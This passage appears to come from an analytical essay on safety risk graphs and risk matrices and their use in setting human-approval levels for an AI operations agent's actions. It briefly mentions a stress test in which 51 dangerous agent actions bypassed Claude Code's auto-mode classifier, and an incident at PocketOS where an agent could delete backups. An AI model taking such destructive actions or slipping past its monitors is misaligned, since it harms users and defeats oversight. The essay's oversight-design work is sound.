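The machinery graph has three parameters with two categories each, which gives eight paths. Severity is S1 for a slight injury that normally heals and S2 for death or an injury that normally doesn't heal. Exposure is F1 if people are in danger seldom or briefly, and F2 if they are in danger often or for long periods. Avoidance is P1 if people can avoid the harm under certain conditions, and P2 if they can hardly avoid it.

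| Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | PLr |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: slight | F1: seldom or brief | P1: possible | a |
| S1: slight | F1: seldom or brief | P2: hardly possible | b |
| S1: slight | F2: often or long | P1: possible | b |
| S1: slight | F2: often or long | P2: hardly possible | c |
| S2: serious | F1: seldom or brief | P1: possible | c |
| S2: serious | F1: seldom or brief | P2: hardly possible | d |
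| S2: serious | F2: often or long | P1: possible | d |
| S2: serious | F2: often or long | P2: hardly possible | e |

For example, a paper-cutting guillotine can sever fingers, its operator reaches under the blade all day, and the blade falls too fast to dodge. This is the last path in the risk graph, which requires PLr e. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) uses a guillotine control built to that level as its worked example.

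A worse rating for exposure or avoidance raises the requirement by one level, and a serious rather than slight injury raises it by two. A slight injury that people often risk and can hardly avoid therefore gets the same PLr, c, as a serious injury that they rarely risk and can avoid.

The ISO 13849 graph has no parameter for how likely the hazardous event is, but a designer who can justify a low probability may reduce the PLr by one level, for example from e to d. Pilz's *Important functional safety standard re-drafted* (2023) reports that the 2023 edition explains how to determine this probability. Since the reduction is limited to one level, a hazard that could kill someone always needs at least PLr b, however unlikely it is. Likelihood can have a larger effect in the IEC 61508 graph, where going from W3 to W1 lowers the result by two levels.

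The 2023 edition also changed how designers rate avoidance. According to IBF Solutions, they now rate five factors A, B or C, including how fast the hazardous situation develops, and the number of each determines whether the result is P1 or P2. The 1997 IEC draft also lists five considerations: supervision and skill, the speed of the event, how easily people recognise the danger, escape routes, and past experience. But it has no rule for combining them, so two designers could agree on all five and still choose different categories. The new method removes that source of disagreement, although the result is still either P1 or P2.

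### Calibrating a graph

Both standards offer their graphs as guidance. The 1997 draft of IEC 61508 says its annexes are "for information only" and that users must define the parameters and their weights for each situation or industry. The current 2010 edition illustrates the principles without giving "a definitive account", according to Interoperable Europe's *IEC 61508-5:2010 Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. IEEE's *Safety of Machinery* (2023) describes the ISO annex as guidance for determining the PLr and warns that it isn't a risk assessment method. Torres-Echeverria warns against using the IEC graphs uncalibrated, since they don't correspond to any particular tolerable risk.

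Calibration means setting the categories and outputs so that the remaining risk is tolerable. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods*, give a formula for each cell of the graph:

highest allowed probability of failure = tolerable frequency ÷ (F × P × W)

In Lundteigen and Rausand's example, the company tolerates an event in the worst consequence category once in a million years. People are always present and can't escape, so F and P are both 1. For the demand rate they use the highest value in the category, 0.1 a year. The safeguard's probability of failure can then be at most 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, a risk reduction factor of 100,000. This is at the edge of SIL 4, and they mark the cell "b". The same cell in the standard's uncalibrated example is marked SIL 4.

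The formula requires a tolerable frequency. *Practical Guidelines and Procedure for SIL Ranking Under IEC 61508/61511* (Wass, 2004) derives one from the policy of the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. The regulator considered an accident that kills 50 people unacceptable if a single industrial activity caused one every 5,000 years, and broadly acceptable at one every 500,000 years. Wass aims for the middle of this range, one every 50,000 years. If accidents with fewer deaths can be proportionally more frequent, this is equivalent to one death every 1,000 years for the whole site.

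This allowance covers every scenario at a site that could kill someone. Wass assumes 100 such scenarios, so each may cause at most one death in 100,000 years. The paper also prints "every 100 years" for the whole site, but this is apparently a misprint, since it would allow each scenario one death in 10,000 years. A company that used that figure would set all its requirements ten times too low, a difference of one SIL.

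For an event that would happen once in 10 years and kill someone who is always present and can't escape, the safeguard needs a risk reduction factor of 100,000 ÷ 10 = 10,000. If the person is there only a tenth of the time, the factor falls to 1,000. Wass shifts the frequency categories so that a round estimate such as "once every 10 years" is well inside one of them (3 to 33 years) instead of at its edge.

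The number of scenarios matters as much as the tolerable risk. *Common Misunderstandings About the Practical Application of IEC 61508* (Pearce, Catmur and Stevens, 2004) describes a furnace trip that might need SIL 1 on a plant with three potentially fatal hazards but SIL 3 on a plant with 100. With 33 times as many hazards sharing the same risk allowance, a required risk reduction factor of 40 (SIL 1) becomes about 1,300 (SIL 3). An engineer therefore can't determine the SIL by looking at the furnace hazard alone.

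### The range of risk behind one result

Even a calibrated risk graph gives a rough answer. Each category covers a factor of ten, so the same four ratings can describe very different hazards. W. G. Gulland's *Methods of Determining Safety Integrity Level (SIL) Requirements* (2004) shows this with a case that follows the path CC-FB-PB with a W2 demand rate, which requires SIL 3.

| | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
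|---|---|---|
| Deaths if people are exposed | 0.1 | 1 |
| Share of time people are present | 10% | 100% |
| Chance of failing to avoid the harm | 10% | 100% |
| Frequency of the event | once in 30 years | once in 3 years |
| Risk without the safeguard | one death in 30,000 years | one death in 3 years |
| Risk reduction from a SIL 3 safeguard | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Risk with the safeguard | one death in 300 million years | one death in 3,000 years |

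The risk without the safeguard spans a factor of 10,000, and the SIL adds another factor of 10 because it is also a band. Compared with Wass's target of one death in 100,000 years, the best case is 3,000 times safer and the worst is 33 times more dangerous. A hazard is unlikely to be at the same end of all five ranges, and the middle of each range gives about one death in a million years, which is well within the target. But a team that sees only "SIL 3" can't tell where in the range its hazard is.

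The ranges also overlap between rows. Lundteigen and Rausand note that an event in row X5 can be less severe than one in row X3. In Gulland's case, the mildest event on the path to X5 causes 0.1 × 10% × 10% = 0.001 deaths on average. An event on the path CC-FA-PA, which leads to row X3, can cause nearly ten times as many. The milder event would still get a requirement two levels stricter. Risk matrices have the same problem of wide categories.

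Foord and colleagues conclude that a risk graph suits a site with many safeguards against different hazards, where each hazard contributes a small part of the total risk. Overestimates and underestimates of the individual risks then tend to cancel out. When one hazard accounts for most of the risk, the other errors are too small to offset an error in its estimate.

### Baybutt's criticisms and the case for screening

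Baybutt objects to parameters with only two categories. The standard definitions classify exposure as either "rare to more frequent" or "frequent to permanent", and avoiding the harm as either "possible under certain conditions" or "almost impossible". People tend to read these as extremes, so a case in the middle fits neither well. One choice may be too cautious and the other too optimistic, and team members are more likely to disagree. Pearce and colleagues cite other researchers who found that a new team analysing the same system is very likely to reach different SILs.

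Baybutt also argues that the graph gives separate parameters to the wrong factors. Exposure and avoidance each have their own parameter but vary by about a factor of ten. The graph combines the frequency of the initial fault and the chance that other safeguards fail into one parameter, the demand rate, even though each can vary by several orders of magnitude.

When parameters overlap, a team can also count the same safeguard twice. For example, it might choose a low demand rate because an alarm lets the operator prevent most accidents, then choose PA because the same alarm would give people time to escape. Each decision seems reasonable, but together they could reduce the requirement by two levels for one alarm.

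Baybutt's improved graph starts with the initial fault. Analysts look up the fault's frequency category in a table instead of estimating it themselves. They then account for conditions such as whether anyone is present, for up to two existing safeguards, and for the consequence. This makes the ratings more consistent if the frequencies in the table are right for the plant.

Defenders of risk graphs mostly accept that they are imprecise and use them for screening. Wass's procedure requires a second, more detailed analysis of every safeguard that the graph rates SIL 2 or higher, and Foord and colleagues recommend the same for sites with many safeguards. They report that a team can assess about 25 safeguards a day with a graph and about five with the detailed method. On a fairly typical offshore gas platform with 300 safeguards, 281 needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2. At those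 rates, assessing all 300 with the graph would take 12 days and analysing the SIL 2 safeguard in detail would take a few hours, compared with 60 days to analyse all 300 in detail.

This argument works as long as the graph rarely underestimates a hazard. The second analysis corrects ratings that are too high, but nobody rechecks a dangerous hazard that the graph rated low. Torres-Echeverria therefore insists that analysts check that a graph is conservative rather than assume it. Auto mode in Claude Code had a similar problem in the stress test described earlier, where 51 dangerous actions never reached the classifier.

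Clive de Salis, who wrote a guide to risk graphs for chemical engineers, defends them more strongly. Torres-Echeverria reports that de Salis believes a well-designed and calibrated graph can match the detailed method and make the second analysis unnecessary. But designing such a graph takes much of the effort the simple one was meant to save.

### Layer of protection analysis and human response

The more detailed method is usually layer of protection analysis. An analyst estimates how often an initial fault occurs and multiplies this by the probability that each independent layer of protection fails. If the result is above the tolerable frequency, a new safeguard has to provide the remaining risk reduction.

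Foord and colleagues apply it to a pipeline fire that could kill up to 50 people. Without a way to isolate the pipeline, a large release would occur once in 430 years. The chance that it ignites is 1 in 10, and the chance that the flame points in a dangerous direction is 1 in 6, which gives one such fire in about 26,000 years. The target is one in 10 million years, so the safeguard needs a risk reduction factor of 385, which is SIL 2. Each assumption is visible in the calculation, unlike in a risk graph, so a reviewer who doubts the 1 in 6 figure can change it.

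An operator could also isolate the pipeline by hand. The analysts estimated a 1 in 10 chance that the operator would fail to do so, but they did not count manual isolation as a separate layer of protection. Counting it would have lowered the required risk reduction factor to about 39, which is SIL 1.

Foord and colleagues allow at most a tenfold risk reduction for an operator's response to an alarm, and only if the alarm is independent of the normal control system and the operator has enough time and an effective action to take. Baybutt allows the same factor for a response within 40 minutes, but no credit for training or written procedures alone. In one of Baybutt's examples, an operator puts the wrong catalyst into a reactor and a high-pressure alarm sounds. Baybutt gives no credit for the alarm because someone would have to act on it immediately. Even with its existing automatic quench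 system, the reactor still needs a SIL 3 safeguard.

The limit of 10 is a convention, and others allow more. Pearce and colleagues suggest no credit for operators with only initial training, but a factor of 10 or even 100 for those who recertify on a simulator. Lundteigen and Rausand warn against relying on the operator for several protection layers at once, because one person may have too much to do in an emergency.

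### A small graph for AI actions

An approval step for an AI agent is a safeguard, and the 1997 IEC draft says that a person can be part of a safety system. But a SIL specifies how reliable a safeguard must be, not how much human attention an action needs. To convert a SIL into an oversight level, a company has to know how many wrong actions each level stops. If the factor of ten applies to approvals, one person's approval reaches the bottom of SIL 1 at best.

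Some of the IEC graph's parameters have close counterparts in AI actions. Consequence corresponds to severity and reach together, since IEC 61511 multiplies vulnerability by the number of people. Avoidance corresponds to irreversibility and to whether someone can cancel the action in time. The ISO graph includes irreversibility in its severity rating, which depends on whether an injury heals.

The demand rate corresponds to the likelihood of error, but it is harder to estimate than it seems. De Salis points out that it is the number of times a year that every other layer fails and the safeguard has to act. For an approval step, this is how often a wrong action gets past the sandbox, the fixed rules and any classifier. Pearce and colleagues suggest typical figures for plant equipment, such as 0.5 failures a year for a level control valve and 0.001 for a vessel. Companies that use agents would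 need similar figures for each type of action.

Exposure is less useful for AI actions. For example, a production database's exposure would always be high because customers depend on it at all hours. The graph has no counterparts for the agent's stated confidence, the user's authorisation or untrusted content, such as instructions planted in a web page, although authorisation can help estimate the likelihood of error. But the IEC draft allows extra parameters for new technology.

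To calibrate a graph for the invented operations agent, suppose its company accepts $100,000 a year in losses from the agent's mistakes and expects 10,000 actions a year. Dividing the loss equally among the actions, as Wass does with deaths, gives a tolerable expected loss of $10 per action. The graph below uses the loss left after recovery, which already accounts for irreversibility. The required reduction is based on the highest values in each category, following Lundteigen and Rausand. In the graph, one person counts as a reduction by a factor of 10, and two independent people count as a reduction by a factor of 100.

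| Loss left after recovery | Chance of error | Can someone cancel in time? | Risk reduction needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | Up to 10% | Not relevant | None | Level 0 |
| $100 to $1,000 | Up to 1% | Not relevant | None | Level 0 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 1% to 10% | Yes | Up to 10 | Level 1 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 1% to 10% | No | Up to 10 | Level 2 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | Up to 1% | Yes | Up to 10 | Level 1 |
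| $1,000 to $10,000 | Up to 1% | No | Up to 10 | Level 2 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 1% to 10% | Not relevant | Up to 100 | Level 3 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | Up to 1% | Not relevant | Up to 100 | Level 3 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 1% to 10% | Not relevant | Over 100 | More than approval |
| $100,000 to $1 million | Up to 10% | Not relevant | Over 100 | More than approval |

Reading the log and emailing the customer both run at level 0. The $400 refund has a 3% chance of error and needs one person's approval if nobody is watching to cancel it. Deleting the production table could cost $200,000, so even two approvals aren't enough. This result corresponds to "b" in the IEC graph.

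A direct calculation can then check the high results, as in the two-stage procedure for plants. The refund's expected loss is $12, which needs to be reduced by a factor of only 1.2, so the graph required more protection than necessary. The deletion's expected loss is $2,000, which needs to be reduced by a factor of 200, still more than two people can provide. These results also depend on how many actions the agent takes. If it took 100,000 actions a year and the company accepted the same total loss, the tolerable loss would be $1 per action, and the refund would need a reduction by a factor of 12.

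The risk reduction credited to humans is the least well-supported number in this graph. The factor of ten comes from trained operators responding to alarms, which resembles level 1 more than an approval. The 13.6% refusal rate of Anthropic's hired testers gives a risk reduction factor of only about 1.16, slightly less than even the refund requires, while the auto mode classifier's 89% gives a factor of about nine. A company's own reviewers may do much better than the testers, but the company would have to measure their performance before crediting them with a factor of ten.

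Two approvals that each reduce risk tenfold give a hundredfold reduction only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. The IEC draft warns that duplicate channels of identical hardware give little protection against design faults, because both channels contain the same fault. Similarly, two reviewers who rely on the same misleading summary of a command can both make the same mistake.

For the deletion, the company would do better to reduce the loss. Pearce and colleagues say that a plant with many serious hazards should reduce them at the source before making its safeguards more reliable. If the system backed up the table immediately before the deletion, and restoring it cost $800, the action would move to the second row of the graph and could run at level 0. The backup would have to be somewhere the agent couldn't delete it, unlike the backups at PocketOS.

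## What goes wrong when a risk matrix sets the level

A risk matrix is a simpler alternative to a risk graph. It is a table with a row for each likelihood rating and a column for each severity rating, and designers usually colour the cells by risk level. Green means the risk is acceptable, yellow means someone should watch it or reduce it if possible, and red means someone must act. For an AI agent, a company could let green actions run at level 0 and require one person's approval for yellow actions and two people's for red ones.

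In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that matrices can rank risks in the wrong order, and found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions. Even so, many organisations already have a matrix they could adapt for AI oversight. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, list uses that include highway construction, counterterrorism and drinking water safety.

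### Three requirements for a consistent matrix

Cox compares a matrix's colours with a numerical risk, calculated as likelihood times severity. For an agent's action, this is the expected loss. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the three axioms that the colours should satisfy.

- **Weak consistency:** every point in a red cell has a higher risk than every point in a green cell.
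- **Betweenness:** an upward-sloping line that starts in a green cell and ends in a red one must pass through a cell of another colour. A small rise in both likelihood and severity then can't turn a green risk red.
- **Consistent colouring:** a cell is red if its risks are at least as high as those in other red cells and none are as low as those in a green cell. A cell is green if its risks are at least as low as those in other green cells and none are as high as those in a red cell. It has an intermediate colour only if it lies between a red and a green cell, or if it contains both risks higher than some in red cells and risks lower than some in green cells.

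Ideally, risks of equal size would always have the same colour. No grid can achieve this, because points of equal risk form a curve while cell edges are horizontal and vertical lines. This is why the third axiom is strict only about red and green.

Weak consistency already means that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell has a red cell to its right. The points where likelihood times severity is the same as at the midpoint of their shared edge form a curve. Because a higher severity needs a lower likelihood to give the same product, the curve slopes downward and cuts through both cells. Green points above the curve are therefore riskier than red points below it, which weak consistency forbids. The same argument works when the red cell is above the green one.

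For example, suppose both cells cover a 1% to 10% chance of error, with losses of $100 to $1,000 in the green cell and $1,000 to $10,000 in the red one. A green action with a 9% chance of losing $900 has an expected loss of $81. A red action with a 2% chance of losing $1,100 has an expected loss of $22, yet it would need two approvals and the green action none.

Weak consistency also rules out red cells in the bottom row and the leftmost column, which hold the lowest likelihoods and severities. These categories start at zero, so even the most severe column includes actions so unlikely that they are less risky than some actions in the green corner. This argument would not apply if the lowest category started above zero.

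Together, the three axioms require the whole bottom row and leftmost column to be green, with no red in the next row or column. A 2×2 matrix can't satisfy them, because a diagonal line through its centre goes straight from green to red. With three colours, a 3×3 matrix has only one valid colouring, with a single red cell at the top right. A 4×4 matrix also has only one:

| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
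|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 2 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

For the invented operations agent, this matrix rates the $400 refund red, with 3 for both severity and likelihood, so it needs two approvals. The deletion of the production table, with 4 for severity and 1 for likelihood, is green and runs with no one watching, even though its expected loss is $2,000 and the refund's is $12.

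The theorem rules out every other colouring but doesn't guarantee that this one works. It works if the categories divide each scale into four equal parts from 0 to 1, because no green risk is then above 0.25 and no red risk is below it. The company's severity ratings rise from a $1 loss to a $200,000 loss in very unequal steps, so no three-colour version of its matrix meets all the requirements.

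Even a valid matrix can rate a larger risk yellow and a smaller one red. With equal categories, a severity of 0.45 and a likelihood of 0.95 give a yellow risk of 0.43, while 0.55 on both scales gives a red risk of only 0.30. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014) point out in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* that Cox intends yellow to separate red from green, not to identify medium risks. This is a serious limitation for graded oversight, because a company that adds middle levels wants them to correspond to medium risks.

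### When the worst errors are also the rarest

A matrix can do worse than chance when severity and likelihood are negatively correlated, meaning that one tends to fall as the other rises. Vatanpour and colleagues describe Cox's example, which uses a 2×2 matrix and this relationship:

frequency = z − severity

The matrix rates a hazard low if both values are low, medium if one is high, and high if both are. Let z be 0.75 and let "high" mean above 0.5. Some hazards then come out as follows:

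| Severity | Frequency | Risk (severity × frequency) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every hazard rated low has a risk of at least 0.125, and every hazard rated medium has a risk below 0.125. If severities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.75, two random hazards get different ratings four times in nine, and the matrix always ranks those pairs in the wrong order. The other five times they tie, and a coin toss would order half of those pairs correctly. Using the matrix and breaking ties with a coin toss therefore gives the right order about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss alone.

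Perfect negative correlation is an extreme case, but Vatanpour and colleagues expect some negative correlation in many practical uses, because organisations work hardest to prevent their most serious accidents. The same could happen with an agent whose developers train it to take special care with destructive commands.

Researchers tested the problem on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The correlation between severity and frequency was −0.81, where −1 is a perfect negative correlation. Even so, every infection that the matrix rated medium had a higher calculated risk than every infection it rated low. Errors appeared only when the researchers added four invented cases based on the pattern in the data. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a real virus with a risk of 3 was rated low. The test was small and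 the severity scores were a matter of judgement, but it shows that a strong negative correlation doesn't always make a matrix useless.

### Range compression and multiplied ratings

Cox uses the term "range compression" for giving identical ratings to very different risks. For example, the ratings for the operations agent's email, refund and deletion all add up to 8, but their expected losses are $1, $12 and $2,000. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

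Some of this compression happens before anyone combines the ratings. In one oil industry matrix, the top severity category starts at $20 million. Thomas and colleagues note that a $20 million loss would get the same severity rating as a $50 billion one, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout.

Frequency categories have the same problem. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the weekly leak gets the higher risk level because each spill is larger. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. An agent that makes a minor mistake in thousands of actions could get too little oversight for the same reason.

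Multiplying the ratings adds another error. Krisper explains that multiplication needs a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, on which twice the number means twice the amount. Replacing "high" and "moderate" with 3 and 2 makes multiplying them look legitimate, but doesn't put them on a ratio scale. Wolters Kluwer gives an example from UK Civil Aviation Authority guidance, where the scores imply that a remote but hazardous event is twice as risky as an improbable but major one.

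Multiplying severity and likelihood ratings can misrank risks even when each step on the scales is a tenfold increase, the condition that makes it valid to add ratings in a risk graph. An action rated 4 for severity and 1 for likelihood has about the same risk as one rated 3 and 2, since both sums are 5, but their products are 4 and 6. For a given sum, the product is highest when the two ratings are equal, so multiplication systematically underrates rare disasters.

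Multiplying ratings can also rank actions differently depending on whether 1 is the best or the worst rating. If the company multiplies only severity and likelihood, the email and the deletion both score 4 and the refund scores 9. If it reverses the numbering so that 1 is the worst, the email scores 9, the refund and the deletion both score 4, and the lowest score has the highest priority. The deletion was tied with the email and is now tied with the refund, although the actions haven't changed. Adding the ratings avoids this problem, because reversing both scales only reverses the order of the sums.

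In another of Krisper's examples, a car leaks half a litre of oil a week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. The car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, while the plane scores 4 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives the car 6 and the plane 4, so the car ranks higher even though the plane leaks more oil, 200 litres a year. Krisper says the car leaks about 100 litres a year, but half a litre a week is only 26, so the error is even larger than Krisper suggests.

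Krisper lists 24 problems, and several matter for agents. If ratings are multiplied and a scale starts at 0, a single 0 makes the whole score 0, so an action rated 0 for likelihood would never need approval, however severe the harm could be. Ratings also leave out the rater's uncertainty. Someone who thinks a command could cost anything from $50 to $50,000 still has to choose one category, and the combination rule then treats that choice as certain.

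Some designers weight the ratings to control the trade-off between them. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, describes a US Army matrix that gives consequence a weight of 0.6 and likelihood a weight of 0.4, without a stated reason. Wall's formula multiplies the weighted ratings, but the scores in the matrix come from adding them. A catastrophic event that almost never happens scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8. A highly likely event with marginal consequences scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4, which is also 2.8. Whether these two events deserve the same attention depends on how strongly the people responsible want to avoid a catastrophe. Wall argues that a matrix's colours and scores are meaningless unless they reflect those preferences.

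### Thirty papers from the petroleum industry

Thomas and colleagues looked for these faults in published work from the oil and gas industry. They found 527 papers that mentioned risk matrices and kept those from 2000 onward that both recommended matrices as best practice and showed one in use. Removing repeated examples left 30.

All 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules. Eight used a structure in which a yellow outcome can have a higher expected loss than every red one. For example, such a matrix could colour a 5% chance of losing $250 million yellow (an expected loss of $12.5 million) and a 45% chance of losing $25 million red (an expected loss of $11.25 million).

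They also tested how much the ranking of three drilling hazards depends on the design of the matrix. Their loss figures are midpoints of ranges, and they had to assume an upper limit for the blowout.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe losses of drilling fluid | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
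| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

If 6 is the worst rating, the blowout ranks last, and the whole ranking reverses the order by expected loss. If 1 is the worst, the lowest score has priority and the blowout ranks first. Five of the 30 papers used 1 as the worst rating, and Thomas and colleagues found no scientific basis for either choice.

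The width of the categories had a similar effect. The researchers made each probability category a fixed multiple of the one below and varied the multiple, keeping 6 as the worst rating. At 2.15, the well-control problem ranked first. At 2.20, the blowout tied for first with the fluid losses. At 2.25, the blowout ranked last, though a matrix designer would have no good reason to prefer 2.25 to 2.20.

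The "lie factor" measures distortion by dividing the relative change in the actual quantity between two categories by the relative change in their scores. In the drilling matrix, the midpoint of the loss category rises from $625,000 to $3 million when the score goes from 3 to 4. The loss grows by 380% and the score by 33%, so the lie factor is 11.4. Nine papers gave enough figures to calculate an average lie factor. The highest average was 5,935, for one paper's probability scale, while another paper's two scales averaged 1 and 3.

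A high lie factor is a problem when people multiply a scale's labels or read a 4 as twice as bad as a 2. It isn't always a fault, because any scale with tenfold steps labelled 1, 2, 3 and 4 has one, even if its users add the ratings correctly.

Six of the papers had enough data to check for centring bias, the tendency to avoid the ends of a scale. In those papers, 83% of probability scores and 52% of consequence scores were in the middle of the scale. If people used all five categories of a five-point scale equally, 60% of scores would be in the middle three, so the consequence scores are not evidence of centring. *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases* (Smith and colleagues, 2009) also found centring in industry ratings of likelihood, but found a systematic upward shift in ratings of consequences.

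The papers also defined the same words differently. In one, "frequent" meant more than once a year, and in another it meant more than once in ten years. Defining the words may not fix this. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned that "very likely" meant a probability above 90% but still interpreted it as anything from 43% to 99%.

The study shows that these faults are common in examples that engineers published for others to follow. It doesn't show that any company made a worse decision because of its matrix. The 30 papers also don't represent everyone who uses a matrix, since the researchers selected papers that promoted them.

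### How people read a matrix

When an agent's action needs approval, the reviewer may see the action's ratings or its position on a matrix. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested how well members of the British public interpret this kind of information. They used the scales of the UK National Risk Register, the government's public list of major threats to the country. On those scales, each step up in likelihood category means a risk is five times as likely.

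In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw two flood risks in one of four formats, then answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks, such as which flood defence had reduced the likelihood most. People who read a short paragraph got 7.2 questions right on average, and those who saw a standard matrix got 7.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Only people who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger toward the top right did significantly better than those who read the text, averaging 7.75.

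The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels on the scales. People who saw the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 got 7.6 questions right on average, and those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 got 10.4. The researchers had told everyone that each step meant a fivefold increase. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, and people with the larger labels could almost read those answers off the scale, but most of the benefit remained when the researchers left those questions out.

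Sutherland and Protopopescu's leaflet about this research, *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, compares a score of 7 out of 18 for an ordinary matrix with 11 out of 18 for a redesigned one that has both the larger labels and the growing cells. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the labels. With the larger labels and the explanations printed on the axes, the standard matrix averaged 10.9 and the one with growing cells averaged 11.1. Text with the larger labels and a separate key also averaged 10.9, so a reviewer may not need a matrix.

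The leaflet also reports that colours bias decisions. People preferred to move a risk from one colour to another, and the effect was strongest among those best with numbers. Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend leaving colour out when the purpose is to inform rather than persuade.

The participants were not professional reviewers, and the risks were hypothetical. Still, the finding about labels suggests an easy way to improve approval screens. They could show "could cost about $200,000" instead of "severity 4", so that reviewers don't have to remember how much worse a 4 is than a 3.

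### The case for keeping matrices

Cox advised using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them, rather than abolishing them. Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, emphasises this and argues that critics often test badly designed matrices in isolation. Few organisations use a 2×2 matrix, for example, and a company can easily stop multiplying its ratings. Talbot also thinks "well-control issues" is too vague for any method to assess, because it covers many causes and consequences. That criticism of the drilling example is fair, but reversing the scale would change the ranking however well someone defined the hazards.

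Talbot explains centring by noting that an organisation facing many likely and catastrophic risks would not survive long, and that few people bother to record risks that are both unlikely and trivial. Most of the risks left to plot are therefore somewhere in the middle. The data in the petroleum study aren't enough to tell this explanation from a bias in the ratings.

Defenders mainly value matrices for prompting discussion and for sorting simple risks quickly and with little effort. Talbot researches the threats before using a matrix and separately evaluates what to do afterwards. Vatanpour and colleagues likewise want to keep matrices as long as the results inform decisions without determining them. Talbot also argues that many successful organisations use matrices, but this argument is weak because unsuccessful ones may use them just as often.

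This defence doesn't apply when a program uses the matrix to set an agent's oversight level, because the matrix's output is then the decision. If the cell is green, no one reviews the action before it runs, including the people who could have noticed that a deletion was in the wrong cell. A matrix may still help a company write its policy, by making engineers and managers discuss how bad each type of error would be. It can also be a first screen, but, like a risk graph, only if it rarely rates a dangerous action too low.

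### Which faults better categories remove

Clearer definitions reduce disagreement between raters. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* shows three ways to define a likelihood category: a word such as "remote", a description such as "likely to occur once per year on one site", or a numerical range such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year. With a numerical range, raters who disagree at least know what they disagree about.

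Adding ratings is meaningful if the categories are logarithmic, with each the same multiple of the one below. Suppose the operations agent's losses are rated from 1 to 6, with $1 to $10 rated 1, $10 to $100 rated 2, and so on up to $1 million. An error probability of 0.1% to 1% is rated 1, and one above 1% and up to 10% is rated 2.

| Action | Loss rating | Likelihood rating | Sum | Expected losses possible with this sum | Actual expected loss |
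|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email a customer | 2 | 2 | 4 | $0.10 to $10 | $1 |
| Refund $400 | 3 | 2 | 5 | $1 to $100 | $12 |
| Delete a production table | 6 | 1 | 7 | $100 to $10,000 | $2,000 |

The three actions are now in the right order. Because ranges overlap when sums differ by one, those actions can still be in the wrong order, but the error can't be more than tenfold. If the sums differ by two or more, the order is always right. Both claims hold only if every category has an upper and a lower limit. An open-ended top category such as "over $100,000" would bring back the problem of the $50 billion loss.

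The overlap disappears if the company multiplies the estimated probability and loss first and sorts only the result into levels. Vatanpour and colleagues describe a similar approach to drinking water safety in Alberta, where assessors calculate a risk from numerical scores and use the result to place it in the matrix. A 2025 framework for weather warnings also keeps the matrix in a corrected form. But these methods need usable numbers, and a poor estimate can still put an action in the wrong level.

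Any scheme that sorts actions into levels, including a risk graph, has other faults. Each level covers a range of risks, and actions at opposite ends of it get the same treatment. The range can be wide. In Gulland's calculation, hazards that all required SIL 3 differed by a factor of 10,000. More levels would narrow each range, but there are only a few practical ways to involve a person in an action. Someone also has to choose where each level starts, and the ratings and arithmetic can't provide a reason for that choice.

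Risk levels also can't be added together. Vatanpour and colleagues quote a warning in ISO's risk assessment standard that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. The operations agent's email has an expected loss of $1 and could reasonably run at level 0. If the agent sends 10,000 such emails, the expected loss is $10,000, five times that of deleting the table, but every email still runs at level 0. The agent's calibrated graph dealt with this by dividing a yearly loss limit by the expected number of actions, which works only if the company updates the calculation when the agent starts taking more actions.

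## Combination rules under which more risk never means less oversight

A company that stops using a risk matrix still needs a rule that turns several ratings into one oversight level. Whatever the rule, raising a risk signal should never lower the level. A rule with this property is monotone. For two actions x and y with three ratings each, the definition is:

if x₁ ≤ y₁, x₂ ≤ y₂ and x₃ ≤ y₃, then f(x) ≤ f(y)

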